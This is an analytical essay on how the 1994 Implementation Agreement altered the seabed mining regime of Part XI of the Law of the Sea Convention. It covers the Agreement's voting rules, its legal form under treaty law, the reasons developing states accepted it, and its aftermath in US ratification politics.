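The 1994 Agreement also created a 15-member Finance Committee. States nominate its members and the Assembly elects them. Consumers, investors, exporters and developing states with special interests must each have at least one member on it. The five largest contributors to the Authority's budget also have seats until the Authority can pay its administrative expenses from other income. The Committee decides questions of substance by consensus, so each of these contributors can block a recommendation.

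How far the Committee's recommendations bind the rest of the Authority depends on which clause applies. Under section 3, decisions of the Assembly or the Council with financial or budgetary implications "shall be based on" the recommendations. Under section 9, they need only "take into account" the recommendations on a list of topics that includes the budget and the benefit-sharing rules. Wolfrum relies on the stronger wording and concludes that the Committee holds the real power over these questions. On that reading, a rule on who receives the mining revenue needs consensus in the Committee, consensus in the Council and then the Assembly's approval. A developing state on the Committee can also block an unfavourable rule, but a deadlock harms states that want to share the money more than states that would rather keep it.

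The guaranteed seat is the change most plainly made with the United States in mind. The 1982 text reserved a consumer seat for the largest consumer of the metals, which the United States could have lost to a faster-growing economy. The 1994 text reserves the seat for the state that had the largest economy on the day the Convention entered into force. That was the United States, which keeps its claim to the seat even if another economy overtakes it. Wolfrum compares the arrangement to permanent membership of the UN Security Council. The comparison is loose because a permanent member can veto a resolution alone, while the United States would need two other consumers to block an ordinary decision, or one to prevent the rejection of a recommended plan of work.

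The negotiators treated Russia similarly. It has a secure consumer seat as the largest economy in Eastern Europe, but the region lost the place that the 1982 text had reserved for it among the investors. The United States could use its seat only until its provisional membership lapsed in 1998.

### Who gained a veto and who lost one

The table gives the number of opponents needed to block each kind of Council decision, assuming that all 36 members vote.

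| Council decision | 1982 text | 1994 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting mining regulations, benefit-sharing rules or amendments to Part XI | 1 | 1 |
| Setting specific policies, approving the budget, closing areas to mining | 10 | 13, or more than half of any chamber |
| Giving directives to the Enterprise | 13 | 13, or more than half of any chamber |
| Rejecting a plan of work that the Commission has recommended | 1, other than a sponsor | 13, or half of any chamber |

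Consumers, investors and exporters gained most clearly, since any three members of one of their chambers can now block a decision that once took ten or thirteen votes to block. Oxman expected the major industrial states to control the consumer and investor chambers. For countries that fear competition from seabed mining, the exporters' veto is less useful than it appears. They can use it to block new policies but not a recommended plan of work, which the Council can reject only with a majority in every chamber.

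The 1994 Agreement left developing states with roughly the same power to block decisions. Eleven of them can now stop any ordinary decision through their own chamber, whereas any ten votes were enough under the old three-quarters rule. Their main loss was the power to pass a policy over the united opposition of the investors, which they could have done with a few allies under the 1982 rules.

Under the 1994 Agreement, industrial states that hold a regional seat and belong to no chamber need twelve allies to block a policy, up from nine. Every Council member also lost the power to save a recommended plan alone, a power that had mainly protected mining companies.

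Wolfrum approved of the new system because, he argued, international rules depend heavily on the consent of the states they affect, and a Council that cannot outvote any major interest has to negotiate. He also thought states could have made most of these changes through the Council's rules of procedure, without a new treaty. Developing countries had long objected that special-interest groups give a few states a privileged position. The Council's rules do give a few states such a position, since four investors have as strong a veto as some twenty developing states.

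Premise 1 of the argument is true of control, but the 1982 text gave member states less control than the argument assumes. They had an equal vote in the Assembly, a Council that could act against the wishes of the mining states, and a say over who could start production, but almost no power to refuse a company that the Commission had recommended. Premise 2 holds for the Assembly, the Council's power to make policy, and control over production. It fails for the vote on plans of work, because the 1994 Agreement made it easier to reject a company, unless its sponsors have enough votes in one chamber to block the rejection.

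## Whether the 1994 Agreement reversed a treaty already in force

According to premise 3, states later weakened the safeguards despite clauses meant to protect them. The change came after states signed the Convention in 1982 but before Part XI took effect. The General Assembly adopted the 1994 Agreement almost sixteen weeks before the Convention entered into force. States applied the Agreement from the Convention's first day in force, so the Council never voted under the 1982 rules and no company held a contract on the 1982 terms.

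When the Agreement was adopted, only preparations for the Convention's seabed mining system had begun. Under a resolution of the 1982 conference, a Preparatory Commission registered "pioneer investors", which could explore a site before the Convention took effect. In 1993 the registered investors were France, Japan, India, Russia, China and Interoceanmetal, a consortium of mostly eastern European states. The Agreement protected their position by giving automatic approval to any pioneer that applied for an exploration contract within 36 months of the Convention's entry into force.

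The Convention entered into force on 16 November 1994, but the Agreement applied only provisionally until it entered into force on 28 July 1996. Brazil, Uruguay and Cyprus, which were already parties to the Convention, declined even provisional application, so the 1982 text of Part XI was formally the law for them from November 1994. All three later joined the Agreement, and the Authority never operated under the 1982 text.

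### Four ways to change a treaty

The general rules come from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). Most governments accept its main rules as binding custom. The Convention distinguishes four ways in which states can alter what they have agreed.

- **Amendment** (Articles 39 and 40) changes the treaty for all its parties. Every state that has consented to the treaty may take part in the negotiation. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a party that rejects the amendment keeps the old text.
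- **Modification between some parties** (Article 41) changes the treaty only among the states that agree to it. They may not damage the rights of the other parties or defeat the treaty's purpose.
- **Interpretation** (Article 31) settles what the existing words mean and leaves them as they are.
- **A later treaty** on the same subject (Article 30) overrides the earlier one wherever the two conflict, but only between states that have joined both. A state that joined only the earlier treaty keeps its rights under it.

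By April 1993 the negotiators had agreed on much of the content but not its legal form. The UN Secretariat set out four options in a note, which the International Seabed Authority's *Secretary-General's Informal Consultations on Outstanding Issues* (2002) reprints.

The first option was a protocol that openly amended Part XI. Its legal force would have been clear, but the consultations had no mandate to renegotiate Part XI. It would also have forced the 55 states that had ratified by then to go back on their ratifications. The second option was an agreement on interpretation, which would bind those states unless they objected within a set period. The Secretariat thought this would work for much of the package, but the new voting rules and the changes to the Review Conference were "full-fledged amendments" that could not be made through interpretation.

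The third option was to set up a small Authority and leave the mining rules to a conference called once mining became feasible. New members could join the Convention without accepting Part XI, but the Secretariat warned that this came close to a reservation, which the Convention forbids. The fourth option was an additional agreement that would become part of the Convention and enter into force with it. Its weakness was that states would have to conclude it in the limited time before the Convention took effect.

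The final text borrowed from several of these options. It is a binding treaty, as in the first, with a quick route for states that had already ratified the Convention, as in the second. It took the link to the Convention and an Authority that grows only as mining develops from the fourth.

### The clauses meant to protect Part XI

The Convention contained several barriers to change. Amendments on mining in the Area follow their own procedure in Article 314, not the general rules in Articles 312 and 313.

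| Clause | Protection | Why it did not stop the 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Article 309 | No state may join with reservations | The Agreement is a treaty between states, and a reservation is one state's own exception |
| Article 311(3) | Parties may not change the Convention among themselves in ways that harm other parties or its basic principles | The Convention had no parties yet |
| Article 311(6) | Parties may not amend the common heritage principle or join a treaty that derogates from it | The Convention had no parties yet, and the Agreement reaffirms the principle |
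| Article 155(2) | The Review Conference must keep the core principles of Part XI | The Conference could meet only fifteen years after mining began |
| Articles 314 and 315 | The Council and then the Assembly must approve amendments on mining, which then go to states for ratification | Neither organ existed |
| Article 316(5) | Three quarters of the parties must ratify such amendments | The rule covers only amendments made through the Convention's own procedure |

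Most of these clauses had no legal force in July 1994. They address "States Parties", which Article 1 of the Convention defines as states that have consented to it and for which it is in force. No state met that definition on 28 July 1994. The Secretariat had observed in its 1993 note that Articles 155 and 314 presuppose entry into force and so did not yet bind anyone.

Article 309 applied even before the Convention entered into force, because rules on reservations apply from the day a treaty is adopted. Under the text published by the United Nations, "No reservations or exceptions may be made to this Convention" unless another article permits them. The easiest solution, in which each industrial state would join and exempt itself from Part XI, was therefore ruled out, but states could still agree a new treaty together.

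Article 311(6) looks like the strongest clause, since it bars both amendments to the common heritage principle and side treaties that derogate from it. Even in force, it would probably not have stopped the Agreement, because it protects only that principle, which the Agreement reaffirms. Anderson, a British Foreign Office lawyer who wrote about the consultations in detail, states in *Resolution and Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1995) that the principle was never open to renegotiation. A state could have argued that the compulsory licences and the funded Enterprise gave the principle its meaning, so removing them derogated from it. But Article 311(6) mentions neither, and the drafters left both to the ordinary rules on amendments and side treaties.

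The remaining reason is consent. No state, including those that had already ratified the Convention, voted against the Agreement in the General Assembly. States that have ratified a treaty must not defeat its purpose before it takes effect, but they owe this duty to one another and can release one another from it. The Secretariat thought that the states concerned could agree to depart even from the procedures in Articles 155 and 314.

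If the Convention had entered into force in, say, 1988, its amendment clauses would have mattered more. A single Council member could have blocked an amendment to Part XI, and Article 314(2) would have barred any amendment that prejudiced the mining system before the Review Conference. The parties could still have concluded a new treaty, but states that preferred the 1982 terms would have had much firmer legal ground for refusing.

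### How the Agreement changed Part XI without rewriting it

Negotiators began with the title. Countries that had ratified the Convention opposed any renegotiation, and states were generally reluctant to call a new conference, which might reopen settled issues. Anderson explains that the word "implementation" was acceptable because it suggested positive action rather than renegotiation, while a broad reading of it allowed changes of substance. Negotiators used the General Assembly to adopt the text because all the existing parties were members. They drew partly on the 1967 Protocol to the Refugee Convention, which the Assembly had handled in a similar way.

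The Agreement has ten articles and an annex, and only the first two articles affect the mining rules. In Article 1, states undertake to implement Part XI "in accordance with this Agreement", which includes the annex containing all the new terms. Article 2 requires the Agreement and Part XI to be read as a single instrument, and the Agreement prevails wherever they conflict. The official text of the Convention therefore still contains the production formula and the duty to finance the Enterprise's first mine, and a reader has to know about the annex to discover that neither applies. Partly for this reason, the International Seabed Authority publishes an unofficial merged version of the two treaties.

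Under Article 4 of the Agreement, any state that ratifies the Convention after 28 July 1994 also consents to the Agreement, so the number of Convention parties outside the Agreement could not grow. Cambodia, for example, signed the Convention in 1983, before the Agreement existed, ratified it in February 2026, and is now a party to both. Article 4 also prevents a state from joining the Agreement without joining the Convention.

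Article 5 gave states that had already ratified the Convention a simplified procedure for joining the Agreement. A state that signed under this procedure would become a party twelve months after the Agreement was adopted, unless it notified the UN Secretary-General that it did not want to. Anderson counted 26 states that could use the procedure, and 17 became parties on 28 July 1995, when the twelve months ended.

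The Article 5 procedure is often called tacit consent, but it applied only to states that had signed. Their silence then took the place of ratification, which usually requires a vote in parliament. The 1993 proposal went further and would have bound even states that did nothing at all.

Article 7 provided for states to apply the Agreement provisionally before it entered into force. A state that voted for the resolution would do so automatically from 16 November 1994 unless it notified the Secretary-General otherwise, which is why delegates held a recorded vote. Signing, acceding or sending a written notice had the same effect. Six states that had voted in favour opted out, as did ten signatories. Russia had abstained in July but gave notice in January 1995 that it would apply the Agreement provisionally.

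Anderson thought this article was the hardest to draft. A U.S. government report in the Senate's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, with Annexes* (1994) explains that without it the Convention would have entered into force "with its objectionable seabed mining provisions unchanged".

Article 6 required forty states to consent before the Agreement could fully enter into force, including at least seven of the thirteen states that had invested in seabed mining. At least five of those seven had to be developed. Three of the thirteen were developing countries: China, India and South Korea. The ten developed ones were the United States, Canada, Japan, Russia and six members of the European Union, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. Any six of the ten developed investors could therefore have blocked the Agreement's full entry into force by staying out.

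The condition also protected the developing countries, because the concessions would become permanent only if enough of the states that had asked for them joined. If too few investors had joined by 16 November 1998, provisional application would have ended, and the 1982 terms would presumably have returned for the Convention's parties. In January 1995 only Germany and Italy had ratified. On 28 June 1996 the Netherlands became the fifth developed investor to join, and the Agreement entered into force thirty days later without the United States, which never ratified.

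### Whether the Agreement amended anything

Anderson says the Agreement modified the effect of Part XI without amending its text, which accurately describes the drafting. Under the Vienna Convention, the Agreement works as a later treaty that overrides part of an earlier one. In substance, it is an amendment made outside the amendment procedure. It goes well beyond interpretation, because a duty to finance a mine cannot be read as a rule that states need not finance it. It is also not a private arrangement between some parties, because every new member of the Law of the Sea Convention must accept it.

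The American government described the Agreement's effect to the Senate more bluntly than the Agreement's title does. The State Department wrote of "legally binding changes" to Part XI, and President Bill Clinton's covering message said that the Agreement "fundamentally changes" the mining regime. American officials had good reason to stress the changes, because they had to show that the Agreement met the objections of 1982.

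Opponents in the United States argued that the 1994 Agreement had changed very little. UNCLOS Debate's *1994 Amendment* collects quotations from both sides of the American dispute, including testimony to Congress by a representative of the ocean mining industry, who complained that the Agreement "does not even purport to amend the Convention" and offers only controlling interpretations, which would not reassure investors. Another critic added that nothing obliges the Convention's tribunals to follow the Agreement. A third objection was that 25 parties to the Convention had not accepted the new terms and might insist on the old ones.

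As the witness said, the Agreement does not use the word "amend", but this matters little because Article 2 gives the Agreement priority in any conflict with the earlier treaty. For a mining company, the result is the same as if the treaty's text had been edited.

The worry about tribunals is also weak. States that have joined both treaties agreed to apply them as a single instrument, and a court deciding a dispute between those states has to respect that. The Seabed Disputes Chamber did so in its 2011 opinion on sponsoring states. Other opponents urged the United States to withdraw its 1994 signature, because signing might already oblige it not to defeat the Agreement's purpose. That advice makes little sense if the Agreement has no real effect.

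A separate doubt is whether the unusual methods of consent were lawful. Sohn (1994) examined this in *International Law Implications of the 1994 Agreement* while the text was still a draft, drawing on older multilateral practice, including treaties concluded under the League of Nations, and on two articles of the Vienna Convention. Article 12 lets a state bind itself by signature alone if the treaty provides for it, and Article 25 allows provisional application. Each technique was therefore established before 1994, but combining them was new and allowed governments to put major changes to a treaty into practice within four months of adopting them.

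### The states that never joined

The objection about states outside the Agreement has the most legal substance. According to the International Seabed Authority's annual report (2026), 155 of its 172 members had joined the Agreement by 31 March 2026. The other 17 became parties to the Convention before the General Assembly adopted the Agreement. Ten are African states, among them Egypt, Sudan, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, four are small Caribbean island states, and the other three are Iraq, Bahrain and the Marshall Islands. The 17 make up about a quarter of the states that had ratified the Convention by July 1994.

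These seventeen states are formally still parties to the 1982 version of Part XI. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention, the treaty that two states have in common governs relations between them. Egypt could therefore argue that the 1982 text still applies between itself and a party to both treaties, and that the other state still owes its share of the funding for the Enterprise's first mine.

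The seventeen parties to the Convention that have not joined the Agreement would gain little by claiming that other states still owe them the 1982 duties. States that joined after July 1994 accepted the Convention only together with the Agreement, and Germany stated in its instruments of accession that the link between the two was fundamental. These states can argue that they never consented to the 1982 terms towards anyone. The claim is stronger against states that had ratified before then, but Iceland was the only developed country among the first fifty to ratify. The claim would therefore be most convincing against other developing countries, which had hardly any seabed technology to license and little money to lend.

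In practice, the International Seabed Authority applies one set of rules to all its members, because its Council cannot count the same vote in two ways. The Authority says the seventeen states take part in its work "under arrangements based on the Agreement". The Secretary-General calls their position an incongruity and wrote to each of them in March 2026 to encourage them to join the Agreement. After three decades of taking part on the Agreement's terms, they would find it hard to insist on the Convention's original ones.

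### The verdict on premise 3

Premise 3 fails on its main point. States changed Part XI before it operated, when the clauses written to protect it did not yet bind anyone, except for the ban on reservations, which does not apply to a new treaty. The episode counts as a reversal under the broad definition used here, but it provides no evidence on whether amendment clauses constrain powerful states that want to change a treaty already in operation.

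The 1994 Agreement shows that a treaty is vulnerable to renegotiation between signature and entry into force. For the Convention, this period lasted almost twelve years. During that time its amendment rules did not protect it, and states that had not joined could bargain over the text as freely as those that had.

### Why the new terms are harder to change than the old

The 1994 Agreement also settled how states could change the mining rules in future. The 1982 text provided two routes. The ordinary one, in Article 314, required consensus in the Council, so a single member could block a change. The other was the Review Conference, which could make changes despite one member's veto.

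| | Review Conference, 1982 text | 1994 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Fifteen years after commercial mining begins | At any time |
| Decision to hold a review | Automatic | The Assembly may hold one if the Council recommends it |
| Adopting amendments | By consensus if possible; after five years without agreement, by three quarters of all parties | By consensus in the Council, then by two thirds in the Assembly |
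| Entry into force for every party | One year after three quarters of the parties ratify | One year after three quarters of the parties ratify |

With today's membership, 129 states could have adopted amendments at the Review Conference over the objections of more than forty others. Once 129 had ratified the amendments, they would have bound all members. Developing countries could have used this procedure to restore a production ceiling or strengthen the Enterprise without any votes from the states with mining companies.

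According to Anderson, several developed countries, including the United States and Germany, had constitutional objections to this. The negotiators first tried to modify the procedure. A December 1992 draft, among the papers that the International Seabed Authority collected, would have let two thirds of those voting adopt an amendment, provided that a majority in each category of Council members approved. Three quarters of the parties would then have had to ratify it, again with a majority in each category. Some delegates had already found a similar, earlier version too weak. The negotiators eventually dropped the Conference, which Anderson calls the simplest solution.

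Section 4 of the annex sets aside the paragraphs of Article 155 that created the Review Conference, so amendments can only go through the Council. If a Council member formally objects to an amendment, the President sets up a conciliation committee of up to nine members, which has fourteen days to find a compromise. If it finds none, the amendment fails. Dropping the Conference gave the industrial states more protection than the draft would have, because one objector on the Council now has the power that the draft gave to half of a category. The United States would have this veto permanently if it joined and took up its guaranteed seat.

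The new procedure is looser about timing. Article 314(2) had barred amendments that prejudiced the mining system before the Review Conference met, and section 4 overrides that paragraph to allow a review at any time. If commercial mining had begun in 2030 under the 1982 text, the Conference could not have met until 2045 or voted until 2050. Changes can now happen much sooner through this procedure, but only if no Council member opposes them. Even the review needs a recommendation from the Council, which three investor states can block. The Assembly still has to review the regime every five years under Article 154, but any measures it takes must follow the existing procedures.

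Section 4 also requires every amendment to Part XI or the Agreement to maintain the common heritage principle and the principles on such matters as the marine environment, monopolies and technology transfer. Article 155(2) had imposed this requirement only on the Review Conference. Every amendment must also leave rights under existing contracts untouched, so a mining company keeps the terms of its contract even if all the parties agree on stricter rules for later ones.

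## Why the majority of states accepted the change

Premise 4 is that major powers and firms brought about the weakening of Part XI. But developing countries, which gave up the most, had a large majority in the General Assembly, and no state voted against the 1994 Agreement. Judging the premise therefore requires explaining why developing countries accepted the Agreement.

### What the United States objected to

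The conference that wrote the Convention adopted it on 30 April 1982. *The Provisional Understanding Regarding Deep Seabed Matters* (Molitor, 1987), an article critical of American policy, gives the vote as 130 to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against, but only the United States did so because of seabed mining. West Germany, the United Kingdom, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and most of the Soviet bloc abstained. France and Japan voted in favour.

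Three months earlier, President Ronald Reagan had set out six objectives for the seabed mining rules. They should:

1. not deter the development of seabed minerals;
2. assure access for qualified companies and prevent a monopoly by the Authority's own mining arm;
3. give states a role in decisions that reflected their interests and financial contributions;
4. not allow amendments to bind the United States without its consent;
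5. set no undesirable precedents for other international organisations;
6. be likely to win the approval of the US Senate, which meant leaving out compulsory technology transfer and funding for national liberation movements.

Some of the clauses Reagan rejected came from American offers. Molitor recounts that in 1976 the developing countries wanted the Authority to control all seabed mining, and the United States proposed the parallel system to break the deadlock. The developing countries accepted the bargain after Secretary of State Henry Kissinger offered to help finance the Enterprise, so that it could start at about the same time as private companies, and showed willingness to negotiate on technology transfer.

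The Reagan administration thought the resulting clauses violated free-market principles and feared they would legitimise the New International Economic Order, the developing countries' programme for shifting wealth and economic power towards themselves. Even critics of the treaty conceded that market forces, not the production ceiling, would probably determine output. The American objections were therefore based substantially on principle and precedent as well as on expected losses.

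### Licences without the Authority

The United States already had an alternative to the treaty in the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which President Jimmy Carter signed in June 1980. The Act lets the government license American companies to explore and mine the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. Congress described it as an interim measure until a treaty took effect, disclaimed sovereignty over the seabed, and ruled out commercial mining before 1988. West Germany passed a similar law in 1980, the United Kingdom and France in 1981, and the Soviet Union and Japan in 1982.

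Broadus and Hoagland (1984), in *Conflict Resolution in the Assignment of Area Entitlements for Seabed Mining*, describe two ways a company could secure a site. The first was to register as a pioneer investor under the Convention. A consortium could register if just one member company came from a state that had signed, but it could later receive a contract only if every member's home state joined the Convention. The second was to obtain a licence under national law. Governments that issued these licences recognised one another's and refused applications for sites that a partner had already licensed.

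In August 1984 the United States, the United Kingdom, West Germany, France, Italy, Japan, Belgium and the Netherlands signed the Provisional Understanding Regarding Deep Seabed Matters. Each promised not to interfere with the others' seabed activities. The Understanding created no governing body and gave developing countries no role. Five of the eight states also signed the Convention, which kept open the option of seabed mining under either agreement.

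This arrangement challenged the Authority's claim to be the only source of mining rights, but it was a poor basis for mining. Molitor argued that investors would not risk billions of dollars on rights that most of the world rejected. Broadus and Hoagland interviewed officials from all the commercial consortia and found that virtually all spending on exploration and technology had stopped by 1984. The consortia were mainly trying to secure legal rights to the best sites. The American government issued exploration licences to four of them that year, but none had applied for a permit to mine by the time the UN consultations opened in 1990.

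### From deadlock to the Boat Paper

By July 1994, 61 states had ratified the Convention. All of them were developing countries except Iceland, Malta and the former Yugoslavia, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994). None of the five largest contributors to the UN budget (the United States, Japan, Germany, Russia and France) had ratified it.

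The first moves towards a compromise came from developing countries. Chile's delegate told the UN General Assembly's *101st Meeting* (1994) that Chile had called for changes to Part XI in 1986. In 1987 the Group of 77 had offered to talk with any interested country, whether or not it had signed the Convention. Anderson gives more weight to the Group's August 1989 offer to hold discussions without preconditions. Industrial states welcomed this offer, although the United States was at first sceptical about the consultations that followed.

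Every item on the agenda for those consultations began as an industrial state's complaint, so developing countries could limit what they conceded but had little chance to ask for improvements in return.

In August 1993 negotiators from five industrial states (Australia, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States) and six developing ones (Brazil, Fiji, Indonesia, Jamaica, Kenya and Nigeria) offered an anonymous draft that became known as the Boat Paper. All six developing states had ratified the Convention. According to the International Seabed Authority, the paper did not necessarily reflect any government's position, but it quickly became the basis for negotiations.

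The drafting group did not include the states with registered claims to mine sites. France, Japan, India, China, Russia and the Interoceanmetal consortium proposed joint amendments to the Boat Paper instead. The negotiators kept no official record of the consultations, so the history rests on informal notes and participants' accounts.

### What developing states said they gained and lost

The General Assembly debated the Agreement on 27 and 28 July 1994. Most delegates were defending a compromise they were about to vote for, so their complaints are more revealing than their praise.

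At the UN General Assembly's *100th Meeting* (1994), Algeria's delegate said that parts of the Agreement went well beyond implementing Part XI and often changed its substance. Algeria had accepted them out of "realism", because it saw them as the only possible basis for bringing in the largest maritime powers. Kenya's delegate said that joining the talks had been "not easy for States such as mine", which had already ratified the Convention. But fewer than a third of the signatories had ratified, only one of them a developed industrial country, and Kenya feared that the balance struck in the whole Convention would erode.

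Iran and Cuba both voted in favour despite their objections to the Agreement. Iran gave the fullest account of what developing countries had lost. Its delegate called an independent Enterprise the main means of putting the common heritage principle into effect. The delegate said it was hard to imagine the Enterprise ever competing with other miners without the reserved share of nickel production and the money for a first mine. Cuba mined some of the same metals on land, and its delegate complained that the Agreement had changed the provisions that gave such producers some protection.

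Poland objected that Eastern Europe's guaranteed minimum on the Council would fall from three seats to two. Negotiators responded with an informal understanding that each region would have at least three members once participation was wide enough. Poland regarded this understanding as political protection with no legal force.

Russia's reasons for abstaining were almost the opposite of Iran's. Its delegate argued that seabed minerals were open to all states on an equal footing and that no group could claim control over the others. He or she also complained about the cost of an Authority that would have no real work for at least 15 years. The Group of 77 rejected Russia's reading of the common heritage principle before the vote.

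In return, the developing countries expected the industrial states to join the whole Convention. They cared a great deal about the parts that did not concern seabed mining. Namibia's delegate recalled how foreign trawlers had plundered the country's fisheries before independence, and pointed to the 200-mile zone it had since proclaimed under the Convention. States already treated many of the Convention's rules as customary law, but the rules would be more secure if the main fishing and naval powers joined the treaty. Indonesia, speaking for the Group of 77, endorsed the Agreement and urged every state to ratify both treaties quickly.

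### Weighing the explanations

Nobody would have reopened Part XI if the industrial states had joined. But they had been refusing since 1982, and the Group of 77 did not offer talks until the late 1980s, so something else must have changed in between.

One change was that each new ratification brought the Convention closer to taking effect, when its members would have to run the Authority without the rich states. Anderson notes that the first sixty states to ratify paid only a small part of the UN budget. The 1982 text based each member's contribution to the Authority's administrative costs on the UN scale, so if those states' share of the UN budget was, for example, 5 per cent, each would have paid about twenty times its usual percentage.

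The Enterprise would have been short of money without the industrial states. If its first mine had cost $1 billion, members would have owed $500 million in loans, but states that together paid 5 per cent of the UN budget would have lent only $25 million of that. Annex IV required the Assembly to agree by consensus on how to deal with any shortfall, but it did not identify a source of money. The Enterprise whose loss Iran regretted in 1994 would therefore have been mostly unfunded.

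The European Commission thought developing countries accepted the need for changes only because of these costs and the political and economic changes of the preceding years. The Commission spoke for governments that wanted the changes, and its account leaves out the value developing countries placed on the rest of the Convention, but its point about costs fits the arithmetic. The Agreement also eased the burden by funding the Authority from the UN budget in its first years.

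The prospects for mining had also worsened. Japan's delegate said that expectations of early mining had been over-optimistic, blamed stagnant metal markets, and cited an expert group that expected no commercial mining before 2010. According to the International Seabed Authority, the Group of 77 increasingly accepted that seabed mining was much less promising than it had seemed in the 1970s. States therefore gave up less by conceding, because a share of profits that might arrive in twenty years is worth little today. The worsened prospects do not explain why states conceded in 1994, since a distant start to mining was also a reason to postpone the argument.

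The first offers came before the turn towards markets. The Group of 77 proposed unconditional talks in August 1989, three months before the Berlin Wall fell. The industrial states' demands had also hardly changed. Anderson, who spoke for the United Kingdom in the General Assembly, said that the Agreement met the objections his government had given Parliament in 1984. Iran and Cuba also voted for the Agreement, and they are unlikely to have done so because they favoured free markets.

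New economic ideas probably made the changes easier for some governments to accept, and certainly made them easier to defend. Mexico's delegate called the case exceptional because of a "fundamental change in the circumstances" and insisted that the changes did not open other parts of the Convention to revision.

Company lobbying is the weakest explanation. Mining firms had an interest in national licensing laws in the 1970s, and in November 1974 one of them, Deepsea Ventures, asked the US State Department to protect its claim to an area of the Pacific seabed. But that interest had faded well before the consultations, and none of the four consortia appears among the registered investors. The ocean mining industry's witness in Congress later attacked the Agreement as too weak to reassure investors. The talks had no official records, so private lobbying could have left no trace, but nothing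 in the available accounts suggests that firms drove them.

Premise 4 is therefore about half right. Industrial states, led by the United States, brought about the change by staying out and naming their conditions. Calling them "major powers" is slightly misleading, because Belgium and the Netherlands took the same position while Russia abstained in the final vote. There is no good evidence that firms brought about the change, although the new terms favoured them. The premise also leaves out the developing countries, which offered the talks, helped write the draft and supplied most of the votes.

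### Theories of holdout power

*Ruling the World* (2000), by the political scientist Lloyd Gruber, offers one explanation of how states can gain power over a treaty by staying outside it. Gruber argues that some states have "go-it-alone power", meaning they can proceed without the others and so remove the arrangement the others preferred. The others then join the new arrangement because exclusion would be worse, even though they would rather have kept the old one. Voluntary agreement therefore does not prove that everyone gained. Gruber's main cases are European monetary cooperation and the North American Free Trade Agreement.

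The table applies this idea to the seabed. The rankings are inferred from how the two groups of states behaved.

| Outcome | Developing states' ranking | Industrial states' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial states join on the 1982 terms | 1 | 3 |
| Industrial states join on the 1994 terms | 2 | 1 |
| The 1982 terms apply without the industrial states | 3 | 2 |

The industrial states refused the 1982 terms, which ruled out the outcome that developing states liked best. Both groups then preferred the 1994 terms to a Convention without industrial members. This is consistent with the vote, in which no state opposed the Agreement, although several complained about it.

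The seabed case differs from Gruber's cases because the industrial states' own mining regime attracted no developing country and produced no mines. Their power came mostly from the fact that, without them, the Convention would lack money, technology and the main maritime states. Staying out was also risky for them, because other states could have begun writing mining rules and filling the Council's seats in their absence.

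Surabhi Ranganathan, an international lawyer, gives more weight to the rival regime. Her *Strategically Created Treaty Conflicts and the Politics of International Law* (2014) examines cases, including seabed mining, in which states knowingly make a treaty that conflicts with an existing one in order to change it. The 1984 Understanding fits this description well. It still had effects in 1994, when Iran was still asking for a review of the national laws and licences.

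It is less clear how much the rival regime contributed to the 1994 result. When Pérez de Cuéllar opened the consultations in 1990, he credited both signatories and non-signatories with having already resolved the overlapping claims to mine sites. By then the two regimes were no longer likely to cause a scramble for the same nodules. The Understanding may have mattered more as evidence that its members would not return on the old terms.

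George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom offer a third approach, based on the content of treaties. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), they define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow treaty is easy to obey, so high compliance may show only that the treaty required little. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), they argue that a small group of committed states can often agree on deeper cooperation than a large and varied one, and can then admit other states as they become willing to accept its terms.

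The 1982 text would have required industrial states to finance a competitor to their own mining companies and make those companies share technology. The 1994 terms required much less, and many more states joined. Starting with a small group of committed states would not have worked here. Most of the states that had ratified the 1982 text had no mining industry to restrain and little money to contribute, so its obligations were heavy only for the states that stayed out. A small group can start a treaty of this kind only if it includes some of the states that the treaty is meant to restrain.

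### What the concession bought

The Agreement quickly brought more states into the Convention. The first 61 ratifications had taken almost twelve years, but the United Nations (1996) counted 106 parties by November 1996, a little over two years after the Agreement was adopted. Twelve of the thirteen states that had invested in seabed mining eventually joined both treaties. Germany joined in 1994, France, Japan and China in 1996, the United Kingdom and Russia in 1997, and Canada in 2003.

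Developing countries had tried to make sure that the industrial states would join in return for the change. Mexico's delegate warned that revising Part XI was "no guarantee that those countries will ratify or accede". Mexico voted for the Agreement but declined to sign until there were clearer signs that the industrial states would join, and it did not become a party until 2003. The requirement that at least five developed investor states join before the Agreement could enter into force served the same purpose for all the developing countries. Iran pointed out that five was a low number, and that major industrial countries might still stay out.

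The United States signed the Agreement on 29 July 1994 and became a provisional member of the Authority that November. President Clinton sent the Agreement and the Convention to the Senate in October 1994, but approval requires two thirds of the senators voting. Jesse Helms, who became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee in January 1995, opposed the Convention and held no hearings on it. The Senate had still not voted when American provisional membership lapsed in November 1998.

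The committee recommended approval in 2004 by 19 votes to none, and again in 2007 by 17 to 4, but the full Senate did not vote either time. In 2012, 34 Republican senators declared their opposition, which was enough to block approval. Since 2025 the American government has returned to using the 1980 Act to pursue mining without the Authority.

Reagan's first five objectives concerned the terms of the treaty, and the Agreement mostly met them. The sixth was that the Senate would probably approve the treaty, which no foreign negotiator could promise. Some later opponents also objected to parts of the Convention that the Agreement had not changed, such as the duty to pay the Authority a share of the revenue from oil and gas produced on the continental shelf more than 200 miles from the coast. Further concessions on Part XI would therefore not have won them over.

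The developing countries could have made American ratification a condition of the new terms, but then a third of the Senate could have delayed those terms for every other state. Because the developing countries did not require ratification, the concessions stayed in place when American membership lapsed, and undoing them would have required consensus in the Council.

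## How the Authority's control has changed in practice since 1994

The Authority has existed since November 1994, so any safeguard that has weakened since then did so under a treaty in force, which is the situation premise 3 describes. Such weakening could happen by four routes, which differ in how many states have to take part.

| Route | How the safeguard weakens | Who can bring it about |
|---|---|---|
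| Text | States amend Part XI or the 1994 Agreement | The Council without a single objection, two thirds of the Assembly and three quarters of the parties |
| Deadline | A time limit passes, and an application to mine no longer has to wait for finished rules | One state that asks for the rules and one company that applies |
| Influence | States or companies with an interest in mining shape decisions from inside, while the wording stays the same | Those who hold the seats and supply the data |
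| Bypass | A state licenses mining in the Area under its own law | One state outside the treaty and one company |

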